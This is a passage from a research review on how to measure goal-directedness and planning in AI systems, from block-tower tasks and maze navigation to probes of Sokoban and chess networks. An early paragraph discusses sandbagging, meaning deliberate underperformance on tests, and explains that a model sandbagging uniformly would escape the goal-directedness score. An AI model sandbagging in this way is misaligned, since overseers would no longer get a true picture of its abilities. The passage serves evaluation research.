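Three other tasks work in the same way:

- **Cognitive Effort:** the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
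- **Plan and Execute:** the model also has to build the towers. Each action has a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and each reply from the environment has a 20 per cent chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- **Combined:** the model has to measure the blocks as well.

For these tasks, the researchers separately test how many arrangements a model can list, how accurately it evaluates them, whether it picks the best one, and whether it can build an arrangement on request.

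The method assumes that a model tries harder on the parts of a task than on the whole task. If the agent in the example also measured carelessly when measuring was its only task, the simulation might predict a tower of 17 cm, and the agent would score 1. The score therefore cannot detect a lack of effort that affects the parts and the whole equally. *GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, suggests that an unexpectedly low score could be a warning sign of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests. But a model that sandbagged equally on both would get a high score.

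### Eight models and their blocks

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each model with 30 random seeds on every task and subtask, using three, four and five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Most of the others fell clearly short on some tasks, especially Information Gathering. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but then took only one.

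Models might do worse on the larger tasks simply because the conversations are longer. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length cannot be the whole explanation, although Gemini 1.5 Flash got worse in some long conversations.

The models keep roughly the same order across the four tasks, which is the main evidence that the score measures a stable property. Everitt and colleagues also compared this order with two simpler measures of persistence. In the first, a model builds a tower that collapses at a preset height, and can then rebuild it or give up. The models' order by willingness to rebuild matched their order by goal-directedness score, except for the Gemini models, which are three of the eight. The second measure is the number of readings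 a model takes when estimating one block's height. This order also matched, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but only when the researchers used medians. The means showed much less of a trend, because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement.

This is some evidence of convergent validity, but it is weaker than it appears. Everitt and colleagues judge the agreement from plots and do not support it with correlations. The eight models also come from only three companies, and models from the same company share training methods, so they are not eight independent cases. The agreement among the five non-Gemini models would be more convincing if the researchers had predicted that Gemini would be the exception. Finally, three of the four tasks use the same subtask results to estimate ability. If those results underestimate a model's ability, all three of its scores rise, so the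 tasks would agree to some extent even if goal-directedness were not a stable property. Estimating ability from separate runs for each task would remove this problem.

Everitt and colleagues also argue that the score differs from task performance. When they rank the models by goal-directedness, regret (the shortfall from the best possible result) shows only a weak trend. The older GPT-4 model and GPT-4o could build requested towers almost perfectly in isolation but did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute, so they got lower goal-directedness scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on that task, but did about as well as their results on its separate parts predicted. This supports discriminant validity, but the formula divides by ability, which lowers the scores of able models, so a weak relation between score and ability partly results from the arithmetic.

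The prompting experiment is closer to the causal evidence that Borsboom and colleagues ask for. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers on the Information Gathering task when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, most clearly with five blocks. The instruction presumably changed the model's effort, not its ability to measure. But the experiment covered one model and one task, and even with encouragement the model fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

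A low score may also reflect competing goals. Developers may train models to give short answers and finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early could be consistently pursuing those goals.

These tasks are now too easy to rank the best models. According to *GDM paper*, the two leading models scored above 95 per cent, and even GPT-4 scored above 70 per cent. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these models often made up the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. Scoring today's models would require harder tasks that can still be divided into separate parts.

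### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It compares predictions based on a goal with random guessing. For a known goal, the calculation has four steps:

1. Assign a utility to each outcome. In the example of the mouse and the cheese, the mouse gets 1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it does not.
2. Construct a range of agents that pursue this utility with different degrees of success.
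3. Find the one that best predicts the real agent's actions.
4. Subtract the predictive accuracy of random guessing.

For a single decision, the agents in step 2 choose action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

$$p_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta U(a,s)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta U(a',s)}},$$

where $U(a,s)$ is the expected utility of the action. With $\beta=0$ the agent acts at random, with a large positive $\beta$ it nearly always takes the best action, and with a negative $\beta$ it tends to take the worst. Among all agents with the same average utility, these are the most random, so the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the level of success. When there are several decisions, later ones affect the value of earlier ones, so the calculation works backwards from the last. The score is

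$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\ln p_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $n_t$ is the number of actions available at decision $t$.

Take the earlier mouse that moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Each value of $\beta$ predicts a different chance of moving towards it:

| $\beta$ | Predicted chance of moving towards the cheese | Improvement over guessing |
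|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.98 | −0.13 |

The best prediction uses $\beta=\ln 2\approx0.69$, which gives the mouse exactly an 80 per cent chance of success. The mouse's score is this prediction's improvement over guessing, $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2-\ln0.5=0.19$. Predicting that the mouse almost always succeeds does worse than guessing, because it gives too little probability to the mouse's failures.

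The score does not change if a researcher doubles every utility, and it is zero if the agent cannot affect the outcome. But its maximum grows with the number of choices in the task, from 0.69 for a single choice between two actions to 6.9 for ten such choices. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that an agent is goal-directed, and a longer task provides more evidence. To compare agents on different tasks, a researcher would therefore have to divide each score by the maximum for its task.

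MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. In another experiment the agent always played optimally, but they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the real goal fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. When they had a neural network search for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score for that function stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal it had actually optimised.

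The search had therefore found a good predictor of the behaviour but not the true goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove a related theorem. If an agent can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, it will score at least as high for goals about the intermediate state as for goals about the outcome. This lets researchers look for evidence of long-term goals in the near future, but the score cannot distinguish an agent's final goal from the intermediate states it needs to reach that goal.

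Applying MEG to language models is difficult. If the utility function can depend on the text, any model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those answers. Researchers therefore have to choose outcomes outside the text, such as where an agent ends up or whether a program works, and a poor choice can cause them to miss a goal. They also need to run other policies in the same environment, so records of past behaviour are not enough.

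### Drawing rewards at random

Xu and Rivera's measure, which needs no named goal, is a ratio:

$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{draw a reward, then find a good policy for it})}{P(\pi\mid\text{draw a policy directly})}.$$

A score above 1 means that optimising a random reward is the likelier source of the policy.

The mouse shows how much this depends on what the rewards are about. Suppose that it follows one of four fixed rules: go towards the cheese, go away from it, always go left, or always go right. Someone who draws a rule at random picks each with a probability of one in four. If each possible outcome gets its own random reward, the scores are:

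| What the reward depends on | Towards | Away | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the mouse gets the cheese | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Which side the mouse ends up on | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mouse that always finds the cheese can score 2, 1 or 0, depending on which facts the researcher lets the reward depend on. When the reward can depend on both facts, every rule is the best one for some rewards, so being optimal for some reward doesn't distinguish one rule from another. MEG has a similar weakness, since it also depends on which outcomes the researcher includes.

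In larger environments nobody can calculate these probabilities directly, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict how a policy was produced. If half of the examples come from each source and the classifier gives a probability $q$ that a policy came from a reward, then $G=q/(1-q)$, so $q=0.8$ gives a score of 4.

Xu and Rivera tested this on 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each. The most useful sign that a policy had come from a reward was that it rarely stayed in the same state. The number of other states the policy could reach was also useful. They connect both features to power-seeking, because an agent that keeps its options open can pursue many different rewards. A neural network did no better than a simple logistic classifier.

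Their experiment on a language model is harder to interpret. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, correcting its predictions on either every token or only one random token per text. They treated the single-token version as the counterpart of a sparse reward, which usually requires looking far ahead. A classifier trained on the activations of both versions could also separate models fine-tuned on another set of problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens per text in between. This shows that the two kinds of training affect the activations differently, but not that either makes a model more goal-directed. Correcting one random token doesn't obviously reward looking ahead, and it gives the model much less to learn from, which could also explain the difference. A behavioural test of the same models would help to distinguish these explanations.

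### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and asked it to choose one move at a time towards a goal square. The model attempted each of 300 grids ten times. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in layout from open floors to mazes.

They estimated the model's policy from how often it made each move on each square, and compared it with the optimal policy using the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

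$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12D(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose that the only good move is right, and that the model goes right 80 per cent of the time and up 20 per cent. The divergence is 0.07. Now suppose that right and up are equally good and the model always goes right. It makes no mistakes, but the divergence is 0.22, because the optimal policy in this study divides its probability equally between the best moves. On open grids, where several moves are often equally good, the share of moves that are optimal is therefore a safer measure.

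That share fell from 97 per cent on the smallest grids to 79 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent on open floors to 67 per cent in the most maze-like grids. The divergence rose as the grids became harder. Both measures mix goal-directedness with skill. Everitt and colleagues designed their formula to separate the two. Applying it here would require splitting navigation into parts and testing the model on each.

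Other tests in the study depend less on the model's skill. Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes don't affect the difficulty, and none made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. The model therefore probably wasn't relying on a habit such as moving towards the top right.

The researchers also added a key to the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model mostly stopped fetching it but still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. This resembles the psychologists' test with a worthless outcome. However, 75 per cent of the model's bad moves were towards the key. In a third kind of grid, there were two equally short routes, one of which had a key on it, and the model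 took the key in 67 per cent of runs. To measure how much the key attracted the model, a researcher would also need to know how often it took the same route when there was no key.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games and similar text that keys lead to progress. A simpler explanation is that some of the detours may come from overapplying an instruction, since the prompt describes how keys work and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. Removing those lines from the prompt when there is no door would test this.

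The team originally wanted to hide parts of the grid as well. In that version, GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model they tried as a check, did the same. They dropped this version because they could not tell whether the models lacked ability or goal-directedness.

### Maps and plans inside the model

The model may have mistaken beliefs about the grid, so Arghal and colleagues trained probes to decode its map of the grid from its activations just before and just after it reasoned about its move. Before reasoning, a probe with one hidden layer identified up to 76 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 39 per cent for a linear probe on grids of the same size. The hidden-layer probe placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it often missed walls. Accuracy fell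 from 75 per cent before reasoning to 60 per cent afterwards.

Of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid, 58 per cent were optimal on the decoded map, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from a poor map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. But across all moves, an average of 83 per cent were optimal on the decoded map, compared with 87 per cent on the real grid. The real grid therefore explained the model's behaviour better, which suggests that some of the decoded map's errors came from the probe and not from the model. When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves, but this would happen with almost any map, since more positions make more moves count as optimal. A useful baseline would be a map with as much error as the decoded one, but placed at random.

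Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. Arghal and colleagues chose this design so that the probe could not use one predicted move to guess the next. Their best probe gave these results:

| Moves predicted correctly from the start | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| First move | 41.5 per cent | 66.5 per cent |
| First five moves | 7.3 per cent | Lower than before reasoning |

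Reasoning may shift the model's attention from the longer route to the next step. Random guessing would predict five moves correctly only 0.1 per cent of the time, but it is a very weak baseline. Routes often repeat a move, so a probe that detected only that the goal was to the right could sometimes succeed by predicting "right" five times. Comparing the probe with a predictor given only the positions of the agent and goal would show whether the probe had found a plan or just a direction.

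### Whether the decoded plans caused the moves

Arghal and colleagues did not show that the decoded plans caused the model's moves, and their set-up makes this hard to show for any move after the first. Each prompt contains only the current grid, and the model outputs a single move without access to its activations from earlier steps. A five-move plan can therefore affect later moves only through the square that the first move leads to. The probe may predict the fifth move correctly because the model tends to make similar moves on similar grids, even if it never follows a stored plan.

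They also patched in activations from a grid in which the agent or goal had moved. Patching a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 runs, even when they patched the text of the grid itself. Patching all layers at once did change it. When both grids required the same move, patching left the move unchanged in all 144 runs, so the patches had not simply disrupted the model. These results suggest that the relevant information is spread over many layers. But they don't isolate a plan, because patching every layer of the grid's text is much like showing the model another grid, and patching every layer just before the answer may copy a decision the model has already made.

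*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) has since provided better causal evidence in another setting. It studied Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B as the model wrote programs with two to four steps, such as checking a list for palindromes. The researchers looked for the program's next step in the outputs of attention heads, the units that run in parallel within each layer's attention mechanism. To choose the heads, they copied head outputs from a prompt in one programming language into a prompt in another, and selected the heads that made the model begin the first prompt's task in the second prompt's language. This gave 122 heads in 28 of the model's 64 layers.

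The researchers used the combined output of these heads to describe the model's next step three tokens before the model began writing it, and were correct over 90 per cent of the time. When they inserted the same output into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same step in different code. A plan for particular tokens would not transfer this way, so the heads seem to carry information about what the model is about to do, not just its next words. The result may also explain why Arghal and colleagues' single-layer patches failed, although the models and tasks differ too much to be sure.

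This evidence also has limits. A language model judged the results and gave credit for partial matches. Blocking the 122 heads from reading the task barely harmed the model's programs, and performance dropped sharply only when the researchers blocked 250, so other heads can do the same job. The prompt also listed the steps, and Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the model keeps rereading that list and comparing it with the code written so far, which would let it follow a goal without storing it. They also note that models of this size do not reliably work around unexpected obstacles, an ability many people would expect of an agent with a goal.

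### What behaviour can reveal about a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals. Two networks may pursue the same goal through entirely different computations, so a probe trained on one may fail on the other. Part of the goal may also lie outside the network. For example, a mouse that reliably finds cheese may represent only something yellow. To illustrate the first problem, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to classify them by task from their weights. Their classifiers did no better than chance.

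That experiment is weak evidence against the studies above, which used activations rather than weights. Networks with quite different weights can respond similarly to the same input, and the classifiers may have been too crude, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge. The yellow mouse is a better objection. As long as all the cheese is yellow and nothing else is, observing the mouse's choices cannot show whether it is looking for cheese or for yellow things. To find out, a researcher has to offer it white cheese or a yellow ball.

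Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far such problems go. They assume an ideal agent that has an internal model of the world, always takes the action it expects to be best, and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where it was observed. Even then, an observer may be unable to predict what it will do elsewhere. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, and patients whose blood pressure also affects their health. The AI might have either of two internal models, A and B, which give these chances of good health:

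| Patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, model A or B | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Patients on a drug that fixes their blood pressure, model A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Patients on a drug that fixes their blood pressure, model B | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The two models match on everything that anyone could observe in ordinary patients. But for patients on the second drug, an AI with model A would choose treatment 1, and an AI with model B would choose treatment 0, so an observer who knows the AI's goal exactly still cannot predict its choice. More generally, the AI's expected advantage for treatment 1 could be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8.

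The range widens if the AI has learned a slightly different goal, just as the mouse may have learned to look for yellow things. If the AI maximises its own idea of health, and counts at least 90 per cent of truly healthy patients as healthy, the possible advantage runs from −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, past behaviour doesn't narrow the range at all, and it runs from −1 to 1.

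These results count against any claim that a score from one environment predicts what an agent will pursue in another. However, Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing an agent in several environments, with different variables held fixed, narrows the range and can rule out some actions. This supports testing specific goals in situations where they would lead to different behaviour, as the test with the useless key did on a small scale. Probes could help distinguish between internal models that fit the same behaviour, if interventions confirm the results.

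A model's stated preferences are also an unreliable measure of goal-directedness. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a gap between the preferences researchers measure in language models and what the models do. The gap appeared consistently across several recent models, although the study excluded the latest frontier models because of cost. A model may therefore consistently favour one outcome over another when asked, yet do little to bring it about.

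## Testing measures on networks whose planning is known

Researchers can check a measure of planning by running it on networks that plan and networks that do not, provided they know which are which from evidence independent of the measure. If probes supplied the only evidence that a network plans, a high probe score could not validate the probe. Better evidence comes from how researchers trained the network, from its success on a task it could not solve without planning, or from behaviour such as performing better when given extra time.

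No language model has an agreed label of this kind yet. The best positive cases are smaller networks that play games.

### A network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues showed in 2019 that a network called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) could learn the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of its rules. The DRC is recurrent, meaning it carries activations over from one move to the next. The version in the studies below has three layers and runs them three times per move.

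The main behavioural evidence that the DRC plans is its better performance when given more time. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, showed the network the same starting position several times before letting it move. Six of these thinking steps increased its success rate by 4.7 per cent. When it didn't have the extra steps, on levels it could solve only with them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. This is good but not conclusive evidence of planning, because extra time would also help a network that needed several passes to take in distant parts of the board.

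The network also paces, walking in loops without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. Making it wait for six steps at the start eliminated about 75 per cent of the early loops. When a loop was replaced with a wait of the same length, the network went on to make the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. Most of the loops therefore seem to give the network extra time to compute.

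Because these facts come from behaviour, they can help to test probes. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether a box would leave it and in which direction. The probes did much better with the network's activations than with the board itself. That comparison is biased towards the activations, because the probes received at most nine squares of the board, whereas the activations at one square can draw on all of it. The thinking steps provide a better comparison, because the board stayed the same for five steps while the probes predicted the later moves more and more accurately. The probes must therefore have been using something that the network was still computing.

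Bush and colleagues also tested versions of the network from the first part of its training. Versions gained more from thinking time when the probes could decode their plans more accurately. Probe accuracy and the gain from thinking time could both have risen simply because training continued, so comparing versions of equal skill would be more informative.

They then designed levels with a short route and a long one, and steered the network towards the long route by adding the vectors that the probes had learned. For comparison, they steered with random vectors of similar length. The table shows how often the network solved the level by the long route, in per cent:

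| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly. For the agent's route, the standard deviation across five random probes was 33 to 38 percentage points. A test with only one random vector might have shown almost no effect or a very large one.

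Taufeeque and colleagues got quite different results for the agent's route. On hard levels from a standard collection, steering with their agent-direction probe changed the agent's move as intended in only 7.1 per cent of cases, compared with 49.3 per cent for their box-direction probe. When they counted a success if any of the three other directions worked without obviously ruining the level, the figures rose to 20.7 and 82.5 per cent. The agent probe predicted the agent's movements fairly well, with an F1 score of 72 per cent. From this alone, a researcher might have concluded that the network represents the agent's route but hardly uses it.

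A later study of the same network suggests otherwise. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the network's 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square, and found 59 "path channels" that store future moves. Steering the agent's movement through these channels instead of the probe raised the success rate from 20.7 to 53.2 per cent. They say the remaining gap exists because the agent's route matters only when it is not pushing a box. Bush and colleagues' levels for testing the agent's route required it to walk to the boxes first, which probably explains much of their success. The low score therefore came partly from a poor probe and partly from the choice of situations.

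Taufeeque and colleagues also erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, and erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

Their strongest evidence concerns how the network builds a plan. They found weights that extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when they multiplied these weights by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level. Their explanation is much harder to dismiss than a correlation because they used it to give the network a new ability. They also found similar weights in four other separately trained networks.

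Whether the DRC counts as a known planner depends on the definition of planning. Bush and colleagues require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. Their evidence for evaluation consists mainly of examples in which the network drops a blocked route for a longer one. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of how good each plan was and could not find one. They tentatively concluded that the network does not compare several plans and choose the best. The DRC is therefore a good positive case for testing measures of whether a network forms a plan, improves it and acts on it, but a doubtful one for testing measures of search.

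### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, normally combines its network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without this search. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token and chooses a move in a single pass.

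Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller, weaker version did not. They looked for signs of the third move, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. They found three:

- Patching the square where the third move would land, with activations from a slightly altered board, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. This is enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The most influential of the squares with no special role reduced the log odds by only 0.55.
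- One attention head often copies information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that single attention value to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. It had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 values together.
- A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

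These results agree well, but they all come from the kinds of measure that researchers want to validate. The main independent evidence is that the weaker network failed on these puzzles, which suggests simple rules do not solve them, although a larger network might just know more patterns. A probe trained on the weaker network would be a stricter baseline than one trained on random weights, because it would show how much of the third move a network can represent without being able to solve the puzzle.

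Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found weaker signs of the fifth and seventh moves. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two about equally good lines of play. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as expected if it compares the two. But the results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The attention head mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, and no head had a strong effect when all three moves landed on different squares. Jenner and colleagues' selection had raised the share of same-square puzzles from 47 to 83 per cent, so their averages mostly describe that type. Cruz concedes that the network might be using sophisticated pattern matching.

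Chess is therefore a weaker positive case than Sokoban. It is still useful for testing behavioural measures, because the network can look ahead and then play the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. Repeating Jenner and colleagues' tests on these "forgotten puzzles" gave similar, somewhat smaller effects. A probe could still identify the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on the puzzles the network solved. A score based on the chosen move would miss the look-ahead in all of the forgotten puzzles.

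Sandmann and colleagues attribute the errors to a preference for safe moves in the late layers. When they steered the network away from that preference, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. This does not by itself show that the network had already worked out the solutions. In a more general set of puzzles, the same steering also led it to solve 34.4 per cent of those it had not solved at any layer. The winning move in a puzzle is often a sacrifice, so steering the network towards riskier moves would help even where it had not worked out the solution. The repeated patching and probing tests are better evidence that it had worked out the solutions to the forgotten puzzles.

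### Networks that have to prepare in advance

Training offers another source of labels. Wu and colleagues' artificial task requires pre-caching, the deliberate preparation that they contrast with breadcrumbs. At each position $n$, a network receives a random number $x_n$ and the result of a coin toss $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n.$$

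If the coin shows 0, the answer is the current number. If it shows 1, the answer is the sum of the sines of the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network would have difficulty computing ten sines at once, but it can compute the sine of each number as it arrives, store it, and add up the stored values when the coin shows 1. The sine of $x_n$ is not needed for the answer at position $n$, so a network that computes it there is computing it for a later answer.

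Wu and colleagues trained ordinary networks on this task alongside myopic ones, which have no incentive to prepare for later positions. Even with $p=0.01$, when a stored sine has a 90 per cent chance of never being used, the ordinary network's error was 0.096 and the myopic network's was 1.10. Linear probes recovered the sine of the current number from the ordinary network's first layer. The probes could not have computed it from $x_n$, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear relationship.

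This is the cleanest available pair of known cases, because the two networks share their architecture and data, and their labels come from how they learned. A measure of preparation that gives both the same score has failed. The pair is less suitable for testing measures of latent planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, which requires more than storing a calculation.

The same method gives less clear-cut cases in natural language. For networks of GPT-2's size, the average prediction error was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a model that could not use earlier positions. A measure that finds little difference between the ordinary and myopic models may therefore be right. Wu and colleagues' larger myopic models, of up to 2.8 billion parameters, are less reliable as non-planners. They had ordinary training before their myopic training, so they may have kept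 some of the preparation they learned earlier.

### Cases where a measure should find nothing

Hanna and Ameisen's model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 makes a good negative case because both probes and patching can give false positives on it. Suppose the network always adds two to the last number it wrote. When it reaches 4, the fifth number after that will be 14, and a linear probe can predict it by adding ten to the current number. If a researcher patches the network by replacing the activations at 4 with those from 100, it writes 102, 104 and so on. The 14 and the numbers leading up to it disappear, just as they would if the network had been planning for 14.

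Researchers can find the mistake by keeping the written text fixed. After patching the activations at 4, they supply the original 6, 8, 10 and 12. If the network then writes 14, the patch affected the later number only by changing the next one. If the patch had changed a real plan, some of its effect should remain. The test is less clear for couplets because the original words may favour the original rhyme, so researchers should compare the rhyme word's probability with and without the patch, not just check whether the word appears.

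Ordinary text provides a different negative case. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,000 passages to predict the tokens a model would write at various distances ahead. The probes became less accurate with distance. At eight tokens, they did no better in any of the three models than a baseline that used only token frequencies. In couplets, the rhyme word comes on average about eight tokens after the line break, and probes at the line break predicted it far better. The probes' success with rhymes is therefore not a result that any text would produce.

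Models may still sometimes plan in ordinary text. Probes trained on so few passages may have been unable to predict exact words from a large vocabulary, even if the activations contained information about a later topic. Verse also differs from ordinary text in other ways. For example, a line of verse is likely to end in one of a fairly small set of words. Pairs of unrhymed lines would be a closer comparison.

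For intervention measures, the negative case is a change that disturbs the network without touching the supposed plan. Hanna and Ameisen, for example, intervened on random features and found little effect on the choice of article. The Sokoban studies suggest making the random set as large as the real one, since erasing 59 channels does more damage than erasing 37. They also suggest drawing many random sets and reporting how much the results vary. Sandmann and colleagues, for example, compared their steering with 50 random directions.

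A random feature is a fairly weak control because it may have nothing to do with the sentence. Features for accounting in general would be a stricter control for an "accountant" feature. If ablating them lowered the probability of "an" as much as ablating the "accountant" feature did, the effect might come from the topic rather than the planned noun.

### Counting correct and incorrect verdicts

With enough known cases, researchers can calculate how often a measure is right. Sensitivity is the share of planners that it identifies, and specificity is the share of non-planners that it correctly rules out:

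$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{planners identified}}{\text{all planners}},\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{\text{non-planners ruled out}}{\text{all non-planners}}.$$

Suppose that a researcher has ten networks that plan and ten that do not, and applies three measures. These results are invented:

| Measure | Planners identified | Non-planners wrongly identified | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
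| Success at the task | 8 | 7 | 80 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Probe | 9 | 6 | 90 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Patching at one position | 5 | 1 | 50 per cent | 90 per cent |

The probe is best when the aim is to miss few planners, and patching is best when the aim is to avoid false positives. But how often a positive result is correct also depends on how common planning is. If ten of 100 new models plan, the probe will flag nine of them, along with 54 of the 90 that do not, so only one in seven of its positive results will be correct. Patching will flag five planners and nine non-planners, so most of its positive results will also be wrong, despite its specificity of 90 per cent.

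Ten networks of each kind are also too few for precise figures. A sensitivity of 8 out of 10 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 49 to 94 per cent. Networks that differ only in their random starting values add less information than the same number of more varied networks, because a measure that works on one will probably work on the others. Researchers need to set the threshold for a positive result on one group of networks and calculate sensitivity and specificity on another.

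If a measure can abstain, researchers should report its sensitivity both with and without the abstentions, because these are unlikely to be random. The method in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, for instance, sometimes returns "can't say", and Nainani and colleagues leave those cases out of their figures. It abstains when the later word already appears in the prompt, which often happens in code. Leaving out abstentions can change the result considerably. If a method identifies four of ten planners, misses two and abstains on four, its sensitivity is 67 per cent when abstentions are excluded and 40 per cent when they are counted as misses.

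Researchers could also calculate sensitivity across prompts instead of networks, but they rarely have labels showing whether a network planned on a given prompt. Removing the attention value in Leela had a large effect in just over a tenth of the puzzles. The test may have low sensitivity, or the network may use this route in only some puzzles. Researchers can't tell which, because nobody has independently established in which puzzles the network looked ahead.

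### From game networks to language models

Success on a game network is only weak evidence that a measure will work on a language model. In Sokoban and chess, every square has its own activations, so researchers can guess where a plan for that square would be, but a sentence has no such map. The DRC chooses among four directions, while a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens and may plan a topic or an argument instead of a word. The DRC also carries its activations from one move to the next, whereas a transformer has to use attention to retrieve a plan from earlier positions. These differences make plans harder to find in language models, so a measure's sensitivity will probably be lower. Jenner and colleagues say that their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models, and present them as proof that a network can learn to look ahead even if it wasn't trained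 as a demonstration of look-ahead.

Researchers learn more when a measure fails on a game network than when it passes. If a measure designed for any network misses the DRC's plans, or finds a plan in a network that counts in twos, they have little reason to trust it on a model with billions of parameters. Ordinary text contains many more regularities that could produce false positives than a list of even numbers does.

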